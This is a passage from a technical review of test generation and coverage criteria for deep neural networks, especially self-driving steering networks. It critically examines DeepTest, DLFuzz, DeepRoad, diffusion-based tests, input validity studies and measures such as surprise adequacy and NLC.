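The released code for *DeepTest* differs from this description. The script for Chauffeur applies each of the two changes separately to the same starting image, so a single attempt never combines them. Changes still build up over several rounds, because later rounds start from already altered images. The script also takes its 100 seeds from a stretch of about 1,000 frames, or roughly 50 seconds of driving, and uses an activation threshold of 0.1 for the convolutional part instead of the 0.2 in the paper.

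The table shows neuron coverage for the 100 seed images, for 7,000 images each made by applying one change to a seed, and for the guided search.

| Network | Seeds only | 7,000 changed images | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first network | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second network | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third network | 97% | 97% | 98% |

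The guided search reached these levels with only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. It tried many more images than it kept, so the small totals don't mean that it needed less computing. In the recurrent part of Chauffeur, the median gain in coverage from a single change was at most 0.4%.

### Coverage and the steering angle

Tian and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between coverage and steering angle to argue that coverage is worth raising. This correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such trend. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo.

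All three correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a very weak correlation would be. Squaring each one gives the share of the variation in ranks that the two quantities have in common, which is 61% for Epoch and about 1% for each of the other two networks. Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage is a good approximation of how varied the inputs and outputs are. Their results support this only for Epoch, and they don't show that Epoch's steering errors occur on images that activate different neurons from the rest.

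### How much may the angle change?

As with two networks, a rule that the angles must be equal would raise an alarm on almost every picture. Tian and colleagues therefore accept an output if

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original picture, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the changed one, $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unchanged pictures, and $\lambda$ is a number that the tester chooses.

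Chauffeur's reported error is 0.06. With $\lambda = 5$, the squared deviation may be up to 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. The angles in the table are made up.

| Human angle | Network, original picture | Network, rainy picture | Squared deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 | accepted |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.49 | alarm |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.49 | alarm |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | accepted |

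The last two rows show a weakness of the rule. In the third row, rain makes no difference and the network is wrong on both pictures. In the fourth, rain turns the steering from one side to the other, and the rule accepts it because the formula compares the network's angle with the human driver's, not with the network's own angle on the original picture. DeepTest therefore needs seeds with recorded angles, but DeepXplore does not. The rule also gives worse networks a larger tolerance, since the tolerance grows with the network's usual error.

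How lenient the limit is depends on whether the reported error of 0.06 is a mean squared error or its square root. If it is a mean squared error, the limit of 0.30 allows a deviation of about 14 degrees on the paper's scale, where 1 means 25 degrees. But the function in the released code for *DeepTest* takes the square root of the mean squared error and prints it as "mse". If 0.06 is such a root, the mean squared error is only 0.0036, the limit falls to 0.018, and the allowed deviation is about 3.4 degrees. All four rows would then raise an alarm.

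The results depend heavily on $\lambda$. For rain, the number of reported errors falls from 6,133 at $\lambda = 1$ to 741 at $\lambda = 5$ and 63 at $\lambda = 10$.

For the seven simple changes, Tian and colleagues added a second condition. They counted errors only at settings where the network's average error on the changed pictures stayed close to its average on the originals. The condition is meant to exclude changes such as a 30-degree rotation, which may considerably alter the correct steering angle. But if brightening the pictures makes the network steer badly on almost all of them, its average error also rises, so the condition excludes the setting that reveals the most serious weakness.

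### Errors, false alarms and retraining

Tian and colleagues report 6,339 errors with $\lambda = 5$. They looked through the images themselves and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms.

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 | |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 | |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 | |
| Rotation | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 | |
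| Enlargement | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | |
| Shear | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 | |
| Shift | 21 | 35 | 0 | 56 | |
| All simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

Nearly two thirds of the errors come from Rambo in fog. This may be because Rambo relies on differences between its input frames, and fog shrinks those differences by lowering the contrast of every frame. Without Rambo in fog, there are 2,227 errors, so one weakness could account for most of the total.

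The share of false alarms is 8% for the simple changes and less than 1% for fog. For the guided search it is about 6%, which is lower than one might expect given that the Chauffeur script allows rotations of up to 30 degrees and the second condition doesn't apply there. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are approximate, and the people who made them had also built the tool.

Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch after adding a random two thirds of the foggy and rainy pictures to its training data, then tested it on the rest. The reported error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original pictures. The test pictures came from the same recording and the same Photoshop filters as the new training pictures, and most of them were probably nearly identical to a training picture. The experiment shows that Epoch can learn to cope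 with this artificial rain on this road, but the network might not cope as well with real rain.

### DLFuzz

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, took the opposite approach to the question of whether a change affects the right answer. They made the changes too small to see, as in an adversarial example. DLFuzz compares a classifier's answer for an image with its answer for a slightly altered copy, and follows the gradient of

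$$\text{obj} = \sum_{i} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{j} n_j$$

where $c$ is the network's confidence in its original class, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the next most likely classes, and the $n_j$ are the outputs of neurons that the program wants to activate. If a network is 70% sure that a digit is a 3 and gives its four next choices 29% between them, the first part is 0.29 − 0.70 = −0.41. It rises as the network loses confidence in the 3.

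The program keeps an altered image for further changes if the image raises coverage and stays close enough to the original. One seed image can therefore produce several errors. By default, the program tries to strengthen the neurons that earlier tests activated most often. This is an odd way to raise coverage, since those neurons already count as covered. Three other ways of choosing neurons gave similar results.

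In a comparison on six networks with 20 seeds each, DLFuzz found on average 339% more errors than DeepXplore with changes that were 90% smaller, reached 2.9% higher neuron coverage and took 20% less time per error. The 339% figure overstates DLFuzz's advantage because DeepXplore stops working on a seed once the networks disagree. On one digit network, for example, DeepXplore produced 20 images from 20 seeds and DLFuzz produced 47. DLFuzz was slower on the largest network, taking 16.7 seconds per error against DeepXplore's 10.5.

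Guo and colleagues checked all 366 images from DLFuzz and found none in which the object or digit had changed. They tested only digit and photograph classifiers. The method would also work on steering networks if the objective pushed the angle to one side. However, it would find sensitivity to faint noise, which is less dangerous to drivers than rain and low sun.

### Generated snow and rain

Realistic weather is hard to create with filters. Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed picture mixed with smoke, and its rain like lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. When a network fails on such a picture, the cause may be a fault in the network or the picture's lack of realism.

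DeepRoad used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. It was trained on sunny Udacity frames and on 1,000 frames each of snow and heavy rain from YouTube. The sunny frames did not have to show the same roads as the snowy or rainy ones. One part of the system reduces a sunny picture to a compact description of the scene, and another turns that description into a snowy picture.

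DeepRoad counts an inconsistency when the steering angles for the sunny picture and the generated one differ by more than a fixed bound. This rule doesn't need a human driver's angle, and it would catch the reversal that DeepTest's formula accepts. The table gives the counts for three Udacity networks at the smallest and largest bounds.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
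|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results look suspicious. Its count for rain is the same at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, so every change above 10 degrees was also above 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The test may also have corrupted Autumn's input. Autumn first calculates how things move between frames, and if the generator draws the snow or rain afresh for each frame, the calculated movement would be meaningless.

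Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their pictures by eye and printed some examples. They didn't ask other people to rate the pictures or count how many kept the shape of the road.

### Tests made with diffusion models

Newer work uses diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until the picture matches a written description. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of giving a road new surroundings or weather. The first edits the whole picture following an instruction such as "change season to autumn". The second, inpainting, repaints everything except the road. The third inpaints, then refines the whole picture so that the road and its surroundings fit together better.

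Depending on the method, 52% to 99% of the pictures were valid, meaning that the road kept its shape. Inpainting did best, which is unsurprising, since it doesn't change the road. Leaving the road unchanged also limits the test, because in a night scene made this way the road is still lit as it was in the original.

Baresi and colleagues tested four steering networks, including DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, in nine conditions. They counted a failure when the simulated car left its lane or hit something, rather than comparing steering angles. In 108 simulations with generated images, they found 600 failures, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own weather and times of day. The extra failures came from conditions unlike the training data, such as dust storms and forests. In sunny, summer and afternoon scenes, they found no more failures with the generated images than with the simulator's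 own.

Human raters judged the editing method's pictures the least realistic, and the method also produced the most failures. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism may have misled the networks. If so, the number of failures is a poor way to choose between generators, because a generator can produce more failures by making less realistic pictures.

Generators also sometimes fail to follow instructions. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, cites cases in which diffusion models produced unrealistic scenes or missed details such as the colour of someone's clothes. The wrong clothing colour hardly affects a test of a steering network, but an extra junction would.

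### What people see in the pictures

A generated image can fail as a test in two ways. It may be invalid, meaning that nobody could say what it shows, or it may be clear but have a different correct answer from the seed image, such as a realistic road that now bends the other way.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured both. They had 220 people label images from five generators, two per image, and discarded images when the two disagreed about validity. All the images had fooled a classifier, but none of the classifiers steered a car. The first figure in each cell is the share of images people considered valid, and the second is the share of those that still showed the same thing as the seed.

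| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Multiplying DeepXplore's two figures for each dataset shows that about 75% of its handwritten-digit images and about 61% of its house-number images were usable tests. Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to test a single network, so these percentages don't apply directly to images on which several networks disagree.

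Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative networks, as DeepRoad does. Sinvad provides the strongest evidence that a realistic image is not necessarily a fair test. Nine out of ten of its house numbers looked real, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct for the rest.

DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is harder to explain, because its changes are barely visible. The original images measure only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may have disagreed with the official label before DLFuzz changed anything, which may partly explain the result. The samples are also small, with 100 images per generator for each kind of digit and 20 for photographs, and narrow, because all were made from images of a 5 or a pizza.

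### Automatic checks and their limits

Checking thousands of pictures by hand defeats the purpose of generating them automatically. One common automatic check uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the images in the training data. If this network rebuilds a new picture badly, the picture is probably unlike anything in that data, and the check rejects it.

Riccio and Tonella found that two such checks agreed with people 78% of the time overall but did badly on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. One check rejected 65 of the 75 images that people judged valid and accepted all 18 that people judged invalid. The ordinary digits all have a black background, and DeepXplore's lighting change often turns it grey, which people accept but the check does not. Both checks accepted every photograph, including some that people could not recognise.

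This kind of check is an especially bad fit for steering tests. A network trained on sunny drives would have trouble rebuilding a night scene, so the check might throw away the pictures the tester wanted.

Baresi and colleagues avoid this by checking only the road. A separate network marks the road's pixels in the original and generated pictures, and the program rejects the generated picture if the two shapes differ too much. To test this check, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of pictures and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs.

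| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejects | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the check wrongly accepted 3% of all pairs (3 of 87). A tester would want to know the share of accepted pictures that are invalid, which is 6% (3 of 51). Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

The check also can't detect when the correct steering changes but the road's shape doesn't, as when snow makes the road slippery. Baresi and colleagues left out snowy weather for this reason, though "winter" is one of the nine conditions they tested.

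Even a small share of invalid pictures can produce many false failures, because a network is more likely to fail on them. Suppose a check accepts 1,000 pictures, of which 60 are invalid, and the network fails on 2% of the valid pictures and half of the invalid ones. It then fails on about 19 valid pictures and 30 invalid ones, so about 60% of the reported failures are false. Because the share of valid pictures can be much lower among the failures than among all generated pictures, someone has to look at the failures themselves, as Tian and colleagues did.

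## Finer measures of what a test set exercises

Plain neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered once any image activates it, so the score stays the same even if a later image activates that neuron far more strongly than any training image did. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) reports coverage for a DAVE-2 network that Pei and colleagues had released. At a threshold of 0.5, the 5,614 ordinary test images covered 79.6% of the neurons, and adding 2,100 images altered by DeepXplore raised this to only 83.1%.

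Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) found a similar result in *DeepGauge* with classifiers of digits and photographs. They measured neuron coverage at four thresholds from 0 to 0.75. It hardly changed when they added adversarial images to the ordinary test sets, although these images make the networks fail. One reason they give is that neurons differ in their normal range, so a threshold that one neuron passes for almost every image may be too high for another. They also object to rescaling each layer separately for each image.

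### Ranges seen in training

Ma and colleagues replace the shared threshold with a separate range for each neuron. They run the training images through the network, record each neuron's lowest and highest output, and divide the range between them into $k$ equal sections. Their k-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all these sections that the test images reach:

$$\text{KMNCov}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists\, x \in T,\ \text{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

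where $S_i^n$ is section $i$ of neuron $n$. Two other measures count outputs outside the training range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test image drives above their training maximum, and $L$ the set that some test image drives below their minimum, then

$$\text{NBCov}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}, \qquad \text{SNACov}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

The left-hand formula is neuron boundary coverage and the right-hand one is strong neuron activation coverage.

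For example, if a neuron's outputs in training ranged from 0 to 10, that range can be divided into five equal sections. Suppose the neuron outputs 1, 3 and 12 for three test images. The outputs 1 and 3 fall in the sections from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, so the tests cover two of the five sections, or 40%. The output 12 is above the upper boundary and falls in no section. For this neuron, strong activation coverage is therefore 100% and boundary coverage is 50%. Under plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, the output of 1 would have been enough to cover the neuron, and the other two outputs would not have changed the result.

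If this is a ReLU neuron, no image can make its output negative, so its boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. The results on DAVE-2 suggest that this is usual. Kim, Feldt and Yoo added DeepXplore's images to the ordinary test set in three steps and used 1,000 sections per neuron. The last column is calculated from the network's 1,560 neurons.

| Test images | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation | Neurons above training maximum |
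|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,614 ordinary | 79.55% | 33.53% | 0.51% | 1.03% | 16 |
| + 700 with one rectangle | 80.26% | 35.15% | 5.29% | 10.58% | 165 |
| + 700 with dark patches | 80.45% | 35.91% | 5.32% | 10.64% | 166 |
| + 700 with changed lighting | 83.14% | 37.94% | 6.60% | 13.21% | 206 |

Boundary coverage is half of strong activation coverage in every row, so no neuron's output fell below its training minimum. The two measures therefore give the same information on this network.

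Strong activation coverage increases much more than neuron coverage when the altered images are added. The 700 images with a rectangle drove 149 more neurons past their training maximum, while the dark patches added only one, though they might have added more if they had come first. But a rectangle filled with an arbitrary pattern can push neurons outside their usual range whether or not the steering angle is wrong, so the measure detects unfamiliar images rather than steering errors themselves.

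The ranges also depend on the most extreme training image. If glare in a single training frame had driven the example neuron to 100, each section would be 20 wide. The outputs 1, 3 and 12 would all fall in the first section, coverage would drop to 20%, and no output would cross the boundary. When Ma and colleagues moved the boundaries outwards by one standard deviation of each neuron's output, strong activation coverage by the ordinary test set fell from 13.5% to 0.7% on a digit network with 148 neurons.

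K-multisection coverage also depends on the number of sections. The same network's coverage was 70.4% with 1,000 sections and 39.7% with 10,000. An image can fill at most one section per neuron, so filling all 10,000 takes at least 10,000 images, however varied they are.

These measures take little compute. For the Udacity data, the tester has to run 101,396 training images through the network once, store two numbers per neuron, and, if $k$ is 1,000, record which of 1.56 million sections the tests cover.

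Ma and colleagues argue that the measures are useful because adversarial images raise them. On a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, adding 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary ones raised k-multisection coverage from 68.5% to between 71.2% and 73.8%, depending on the attack. But doubling a test set often raises its coverage anyway, and they did not add 10,000 more ordinary images for comparison. One attack, which makes especially small changes to the images, left strong activation coverage unchanged at 14.9%.

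### The strongest neurons in each layer

Ma and colleagues also count neurons by rank. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the $k$ strongest in their layer for at least one image:

$$\text{TKNCov}(T,k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \text{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

where $\text{top}_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest neurons in layer $i$ for image $x$. If a layer outputs 3, 7 and 5, its two strongest neurons are the second and the third. The measure needs no training data, and it ignores how strong the response is.

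A tester can also count how many different patterns a test set produces, where a pattern is the combination of the $k$ strongest neurons in each layer. In large networks, nearly every image can have its own pattern, so counting patterns is hardly different from counting images. On both of Ma and colleagues' photograph classifiers, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns even with $k = 1$. By contrast, a digit network with 52 neurons produced only 76 patterns from 10,000 images.

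### One neuron's effect on another

Measures that treat each neuron separately miss faults like DeepXplore's clown, which occurs only when "Nose" and "Red" are active together. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) from avionics, where guidance calls for it in the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

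Say a program brakes if there is an obstacle or a red light, and the car is moving. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Obstacle | Red light | Moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the obstacle, tests 3 and 4 only in the red light, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the car is moving. The outcome changes in each pair.

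In a neural network, Sun and colleagues treat every neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their closest equivalent to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage. It counts a pair of neurons in adjacent layers as covered if the test set has two images between which

- the neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off,
- every other neuron in that layer stays on or stays off, and
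- the neuron in the later layer switches on or off.

The score is the share of pairs covered. With $O$ for the set of neuron pairs and $f$ for the rule,

$$M_f(T) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in O : \exists\, x_1, x_2 \in T,\ f(\alpha, x_1, x_2)\}|}{|O|}$$

Three variants accept a large change in value instead of a switch in the earlier neuron, the later neuron, or both. The tester has to decide how large the change must be. Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double in one variant and to grow at least fivefold in another, and they describe these choices as experimental.

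Complete sign-sign coverage implies complete neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, since a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two images. But it doesn't guarantee that the earlier neuron caused the switch, because the outputs of the other neurons in its layer can change a lot as long as none of them switches on or off. This happens in Sun and colleagues' worked example. A neuron in the later layer receives $2a - 7b + c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the outputs of the three neurons before it.

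| Image | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $2a - 7b + c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

The rule attributes the later neuron's change to the first neuron, which switches off. The second neuron rises from 0 to 2 but doesn't count as switching, because the definition treats a sum of exactly 0 as on. Without the second neuron's rise, the total would have fallen only from 0.8 to 0, and the later neuron would still count as on. That rise causes the rest of the drop, from 0 to −14.

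The measure may also miss the clown. Like MC/DC, it requires only one pair of images in which "Nose" makes a difference, not every combination of "Nose" with the other neurons, so a pair without any red would satisfy it.

Measures that count pairs of neurons require much more work than measures that count single neurons. If each filter counts as one neuron, DAVE-orig has 1,560 neurons and about 206,000 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. Ordinary road pictures are unlikely to cover many of these pairs, because going from one picture to another usually switches many neurons at once, so the tester has to construct suitable pairs of images.

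Sun and colleagues search for these image pairs in two ways. A ReLU network is linear as long as every neuron keeps its on or off state, so a standard solver can look for the closest image that meets the conditions. They took this approach from *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). For larger networks they follow a gradient, which is faster but can miss a pair that exists. They tested the solver on ten digit networks with three to five hidden layers of fewer than 100 neurons each. It reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%, and 6% to 19% of the image pairs contained an adversarial example.

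*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the idea to whole feature maps (all the positions of one filter) to make it usable on large networks, since this reduces the number of pairs. But under Sun and colleagues' definition, a group of neurons switches only if every neuron in it does, so a filter in the first layer of DAVE-2 would switch only if all 3,038 of its positions did.

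### Distance from the training data

All these scores describe a whole test set, and a tester can learn little from them about a single image. Kim, Feldt and Yoo wanted to score each image so that a tester could decide which ones to keep. Their measure, called surprise adequacy, is how unusual the network's response to an image is compared with its responses to the training images.

They write the outputs of a chosen layer for image $x$ as a list $\alpha(x)$, and estimate how densely the training images' lists crowd around it:

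$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x_i \in X} K(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)), \qquad \text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of training images and $K$ is a bell curve that is highest when the two lists are equal. An image in a region with density 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3, and one in a region with density 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9.

To turn surprise into a coverage measure, the tester divides the scale from 0 to an upper bound into equal buckets and calculates the share that contain at least one image. The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and very surprising images may be useless. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo compared pictures that DeepTest had altered, the more surprising ones were harder for a person to make out.

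They also define a version based on distance. It is the distance from the new image's list to the nearest list from a training image of the same class, divided by the distance from that training image's list to the nearest one from another class. They don't use this version for steering because steering angles have no classes.

On the four DAVE-2 test sets in the table above, surprise coverage was 30%, 42%, 42% and 76%. The 700 images with changed lighting filled 340 more of the 1,000 buckets but raised k-multisection coverage by only two points. On Chauffeur, 3,000 images altered by DeepTest's method raised surprise coverage from 48.9% to 58.4% and neuron coverage from 22.1% to 22.8%.

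These percentages depend on settings that Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose by hand. They used a single convolutional layer in each network, with an upper bound of 150 for DAVE-2 and 5 for Chauffeur. The 76% and the 58.4% are therefore not comparable, and a different bound would have given different figures for the same images.

They also tested whether a developer can use surprise to choose images for retraining. They picked 100 altered images at random from a range of surprise values that ran from 0 to a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the upper bound. They then trained DAVE-2 on those images for five more rounds and measured its mean squared error on all the images altered in the same way. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

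| Kind of change | Before retraining | Up to ¼ | Up to ½ | Up to ¾ | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectangle | 0.4212 | 0.0586 | 0.0540 | 0.0554 | 0.0553 |
| Dark patches | 0.0964 | 0.0539 | 0.0562 | 0.0544 | 0.0561 |
| Lighting | 0.3822 | 0.0573 | 0.0560 | 0.0570 | 0.0601 |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the choice of range hardly mattered. The full range is the most varied and so should have been best, but it never had the lowest error, and for lighting it had the highest. Most differences between ranges were smaller than the variation between runs, whose standard deviation reached 0.014. Kim, Feldt and Yoo base their conclusion that surprise can guide retraining on the 13 of their 23 comparisons in which the full range did best, but all 13 were on digits and small photographs.

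The units of these errors are also unclear. Kim, Feldt and Yoo report a mean squared error of 0.09 for the network on ordinary test images, whereas Pei and colleagues' figure for DAVE-orig implies 0.0009. The two would agree if 0.09 were a percentage. If it isn't, the retrained network did better on altered images than the original network did on ordinary ones.

Surprise takes more computation than a range because the tester has to compare each new image with the training images. Kim, Feldt and Yoo could not use all the neurons of a network at once because the calculation lost precision.

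### Paths through the network

A neuron can be strongly active, or surprisingly active, without having much influence on the answer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, therefore count only neurons that matter to the network's decision. Their neuron path coverage begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer according to how much they contributed. The shares in every layer add up to the output:

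$$y = \sum_{i \in l} R_i^{(l)} \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

where $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. The neurons with the largest relevance in each layer form the image's critical decision path.

Xie and colleagues work out this path for every training image. Within each predicted class, they group similar paths and merge each group into one typical path, so that a tester doesn't have to compare new images with every training image. One version of the measure compares the neurons on a new image's path with those on the typical path. Another compares how strongly the neurons along the path respond. A test set scores higher if its images differ from the typical paths in more ways.

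When Xie and colleagues masked the neurons on an image's path, the network's prediction changed in 98.9% of cases on average. The prediction therefore depends on these neurons, which nobody has shown for neurons that merely pass a threshold. Xie and colleagues describe the extra computing time as modest, although each image needs a backward calculation through the network.

The method is hard to transfer to steering because it groups paths by class, so a tester would first have to sort the steering angles into classes. Straight roads are also difficult because the correct output is close to zero. The relevances in each layer then also add up to about zero, and large contributions to the left and right can cancel out. Ranking neurons by positive relevance would keep only those that pull the wheel one way.

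### The spread of a layer's outputs

Yuan and colleagues introduced NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, in 2023 to avoid thresholds and sections altogether. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread and how the neurons vary together. For two neurons, the covariance is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. NLC adds up the sizes of all the covariances in a layer, divides by the number of entries, and sums over the layers:

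$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\text{cov}(o_i, o_j)|$$

where $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$ and $o_i$ is the output of neuron $i$.

Yuan and colleagues derived this measure from eight requirements. Among other things, a measure should use the neurons' continuous outputs, account for correlations between neurons, run efficiently on graphics cards and have no settings for the tester to choose. By their analysis, no earlier criterion meets all eight. The formula doesn't involve classes, so it would work on a steering network. The main drawback is the size of the covariance table, which has about 1.35 million entries for the 1,164-neuron layer in DAVE-orig.

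### The 2026 review of NLC

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower it. If a neuron outputs 0 and 10 on two test images, the variance of its outputs is 25. Adding two more images, with outputs 4 and 6, lowers the variance to 13, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did.

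Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so they update the score only when a new test raises it and otherwise ignore the test. But this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If 0 and 10 come first, the variance reaches 25 and the program ignores 4 and 6, but if 4 and 6 come first, the program keeps all four values and the variance ends at 13.

To measure the effect of input order, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test sets of six image classifiers 20 times each. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest for small photographs and 7.5% to 10.4% below for larger ones. This variation makes it harder to compare test sets with close scores, but it would not hide a large difference.

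NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues argue in their original paper that coverage of a neural network is not comparable to code coverage, and that developers should try to make it as high as possible. The reviewers accept that a score without a maximum can still guide an automatic search, and they consider that part of Yuan and colleagues' evaluation well designed. But even as a relative score, NLC depends on how a network is scaled. The tenfold rescaling of a ReLU neuron described earlier raises the neuron's variance a hundredfold without changing any steering angle.

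A layer with large outputs can dominate the score for the same reason. In the reviewers' experiments on classifiers, whose last layer has an output for every class, that layer always contributed more than 89% of the total. The last layer of DAVE-2 outputs only the steering angle, with a variance of perhaps 0.04 if the angle is in radians, so another layer would probably dominate.

Summing the covariances also discards information about which neurons vary together. The reviewers suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs spread over. This would be awkward in a ReLU network because the determinant is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies, such as one that is off for every test image. The determinant is also zero unless there are more images than neurons, so the largest layer of DAVE-orig would score zero for the first 1,164 images.

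The dispute over the evidence for NLC is harder to settle. Yuan and colleagues judged each coverage criterion by whether it ranked test sets in the order they considered right. In one comparison, they assumed that 10,000 ordinary images should score higher than 10,000 copies of 100 images with random noise added, because the ordinary images are more varied. In another, they assumed that 10,000 ordinary images should score higher than 1,000 images with adversarial noise too weak to change the network's answer.

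Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object, with counterexamples, that coverage is not the same as variety or the ability to reveal faults. They made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a classifier and checked how many each test set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44, and those with weak adversarial noise exposed 46. The noisy images therefore have some value, but a difference of two is small, and they don't say whether they kept to 1,000 noisy images.

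Their counterexample on variety is less convincing. They show that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images can produce nearly the same average distribution of neuron outputs as the full test set. But a small random sample usually resembles the full set on average too, and that doesn't mean it contains as many different cases. Yuan and colleagues' assumption that 10,000 different photographs are more varied than noisy copies of 100 still seems reasonable.

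Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped create surprise adequacy, a competitor of NLC, but anyone can check their mathematical objections with four numbers.

### Choosing a measure for a steering network

In their survey of 89 papers, Guo and colleagues list applying coverage-guided methods to other tasks and models as an open challenge. Ma, Sun and Xie, each with colleagues, developed their measures on classifiers. Many of the definitions still apply to steering networks because they use only the hidden layers.

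Access to training data is a more practical obstacle. An outside tester who has a network's weights may still lack its training data, and so be unable to compute the ranges, surprise values or typical paths. Retraining causes a related problem for the developer because it changes the weights. The ranges then have to be measured again, and the same test set can get a different score on the new network.

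| Measure | What it counts | Training data needed | Settings to choose | Usable for steering angles | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons above a threshold | no | threshold | yes | almost none |
| k-multisection | sections of each neuron's training range | yes | number of sections | yes | one run over the training images |
| Boundary, strong activation | neurons outside their training range | yes | none, or a margin | yes | one run over the training images |
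| Top-k neurons | neurons that have been among the strongest in their layer | no | $k$ | yes | almost none |
| Sign-sign | pairs of neurons that switch together | no | none | yes, in hidden layers | constructing pairs of images |
| Surprise, by likelihood | levels of unfamiliarity | yes | layer, number of buckets, upper bound | yes | comparing each image with the training images |
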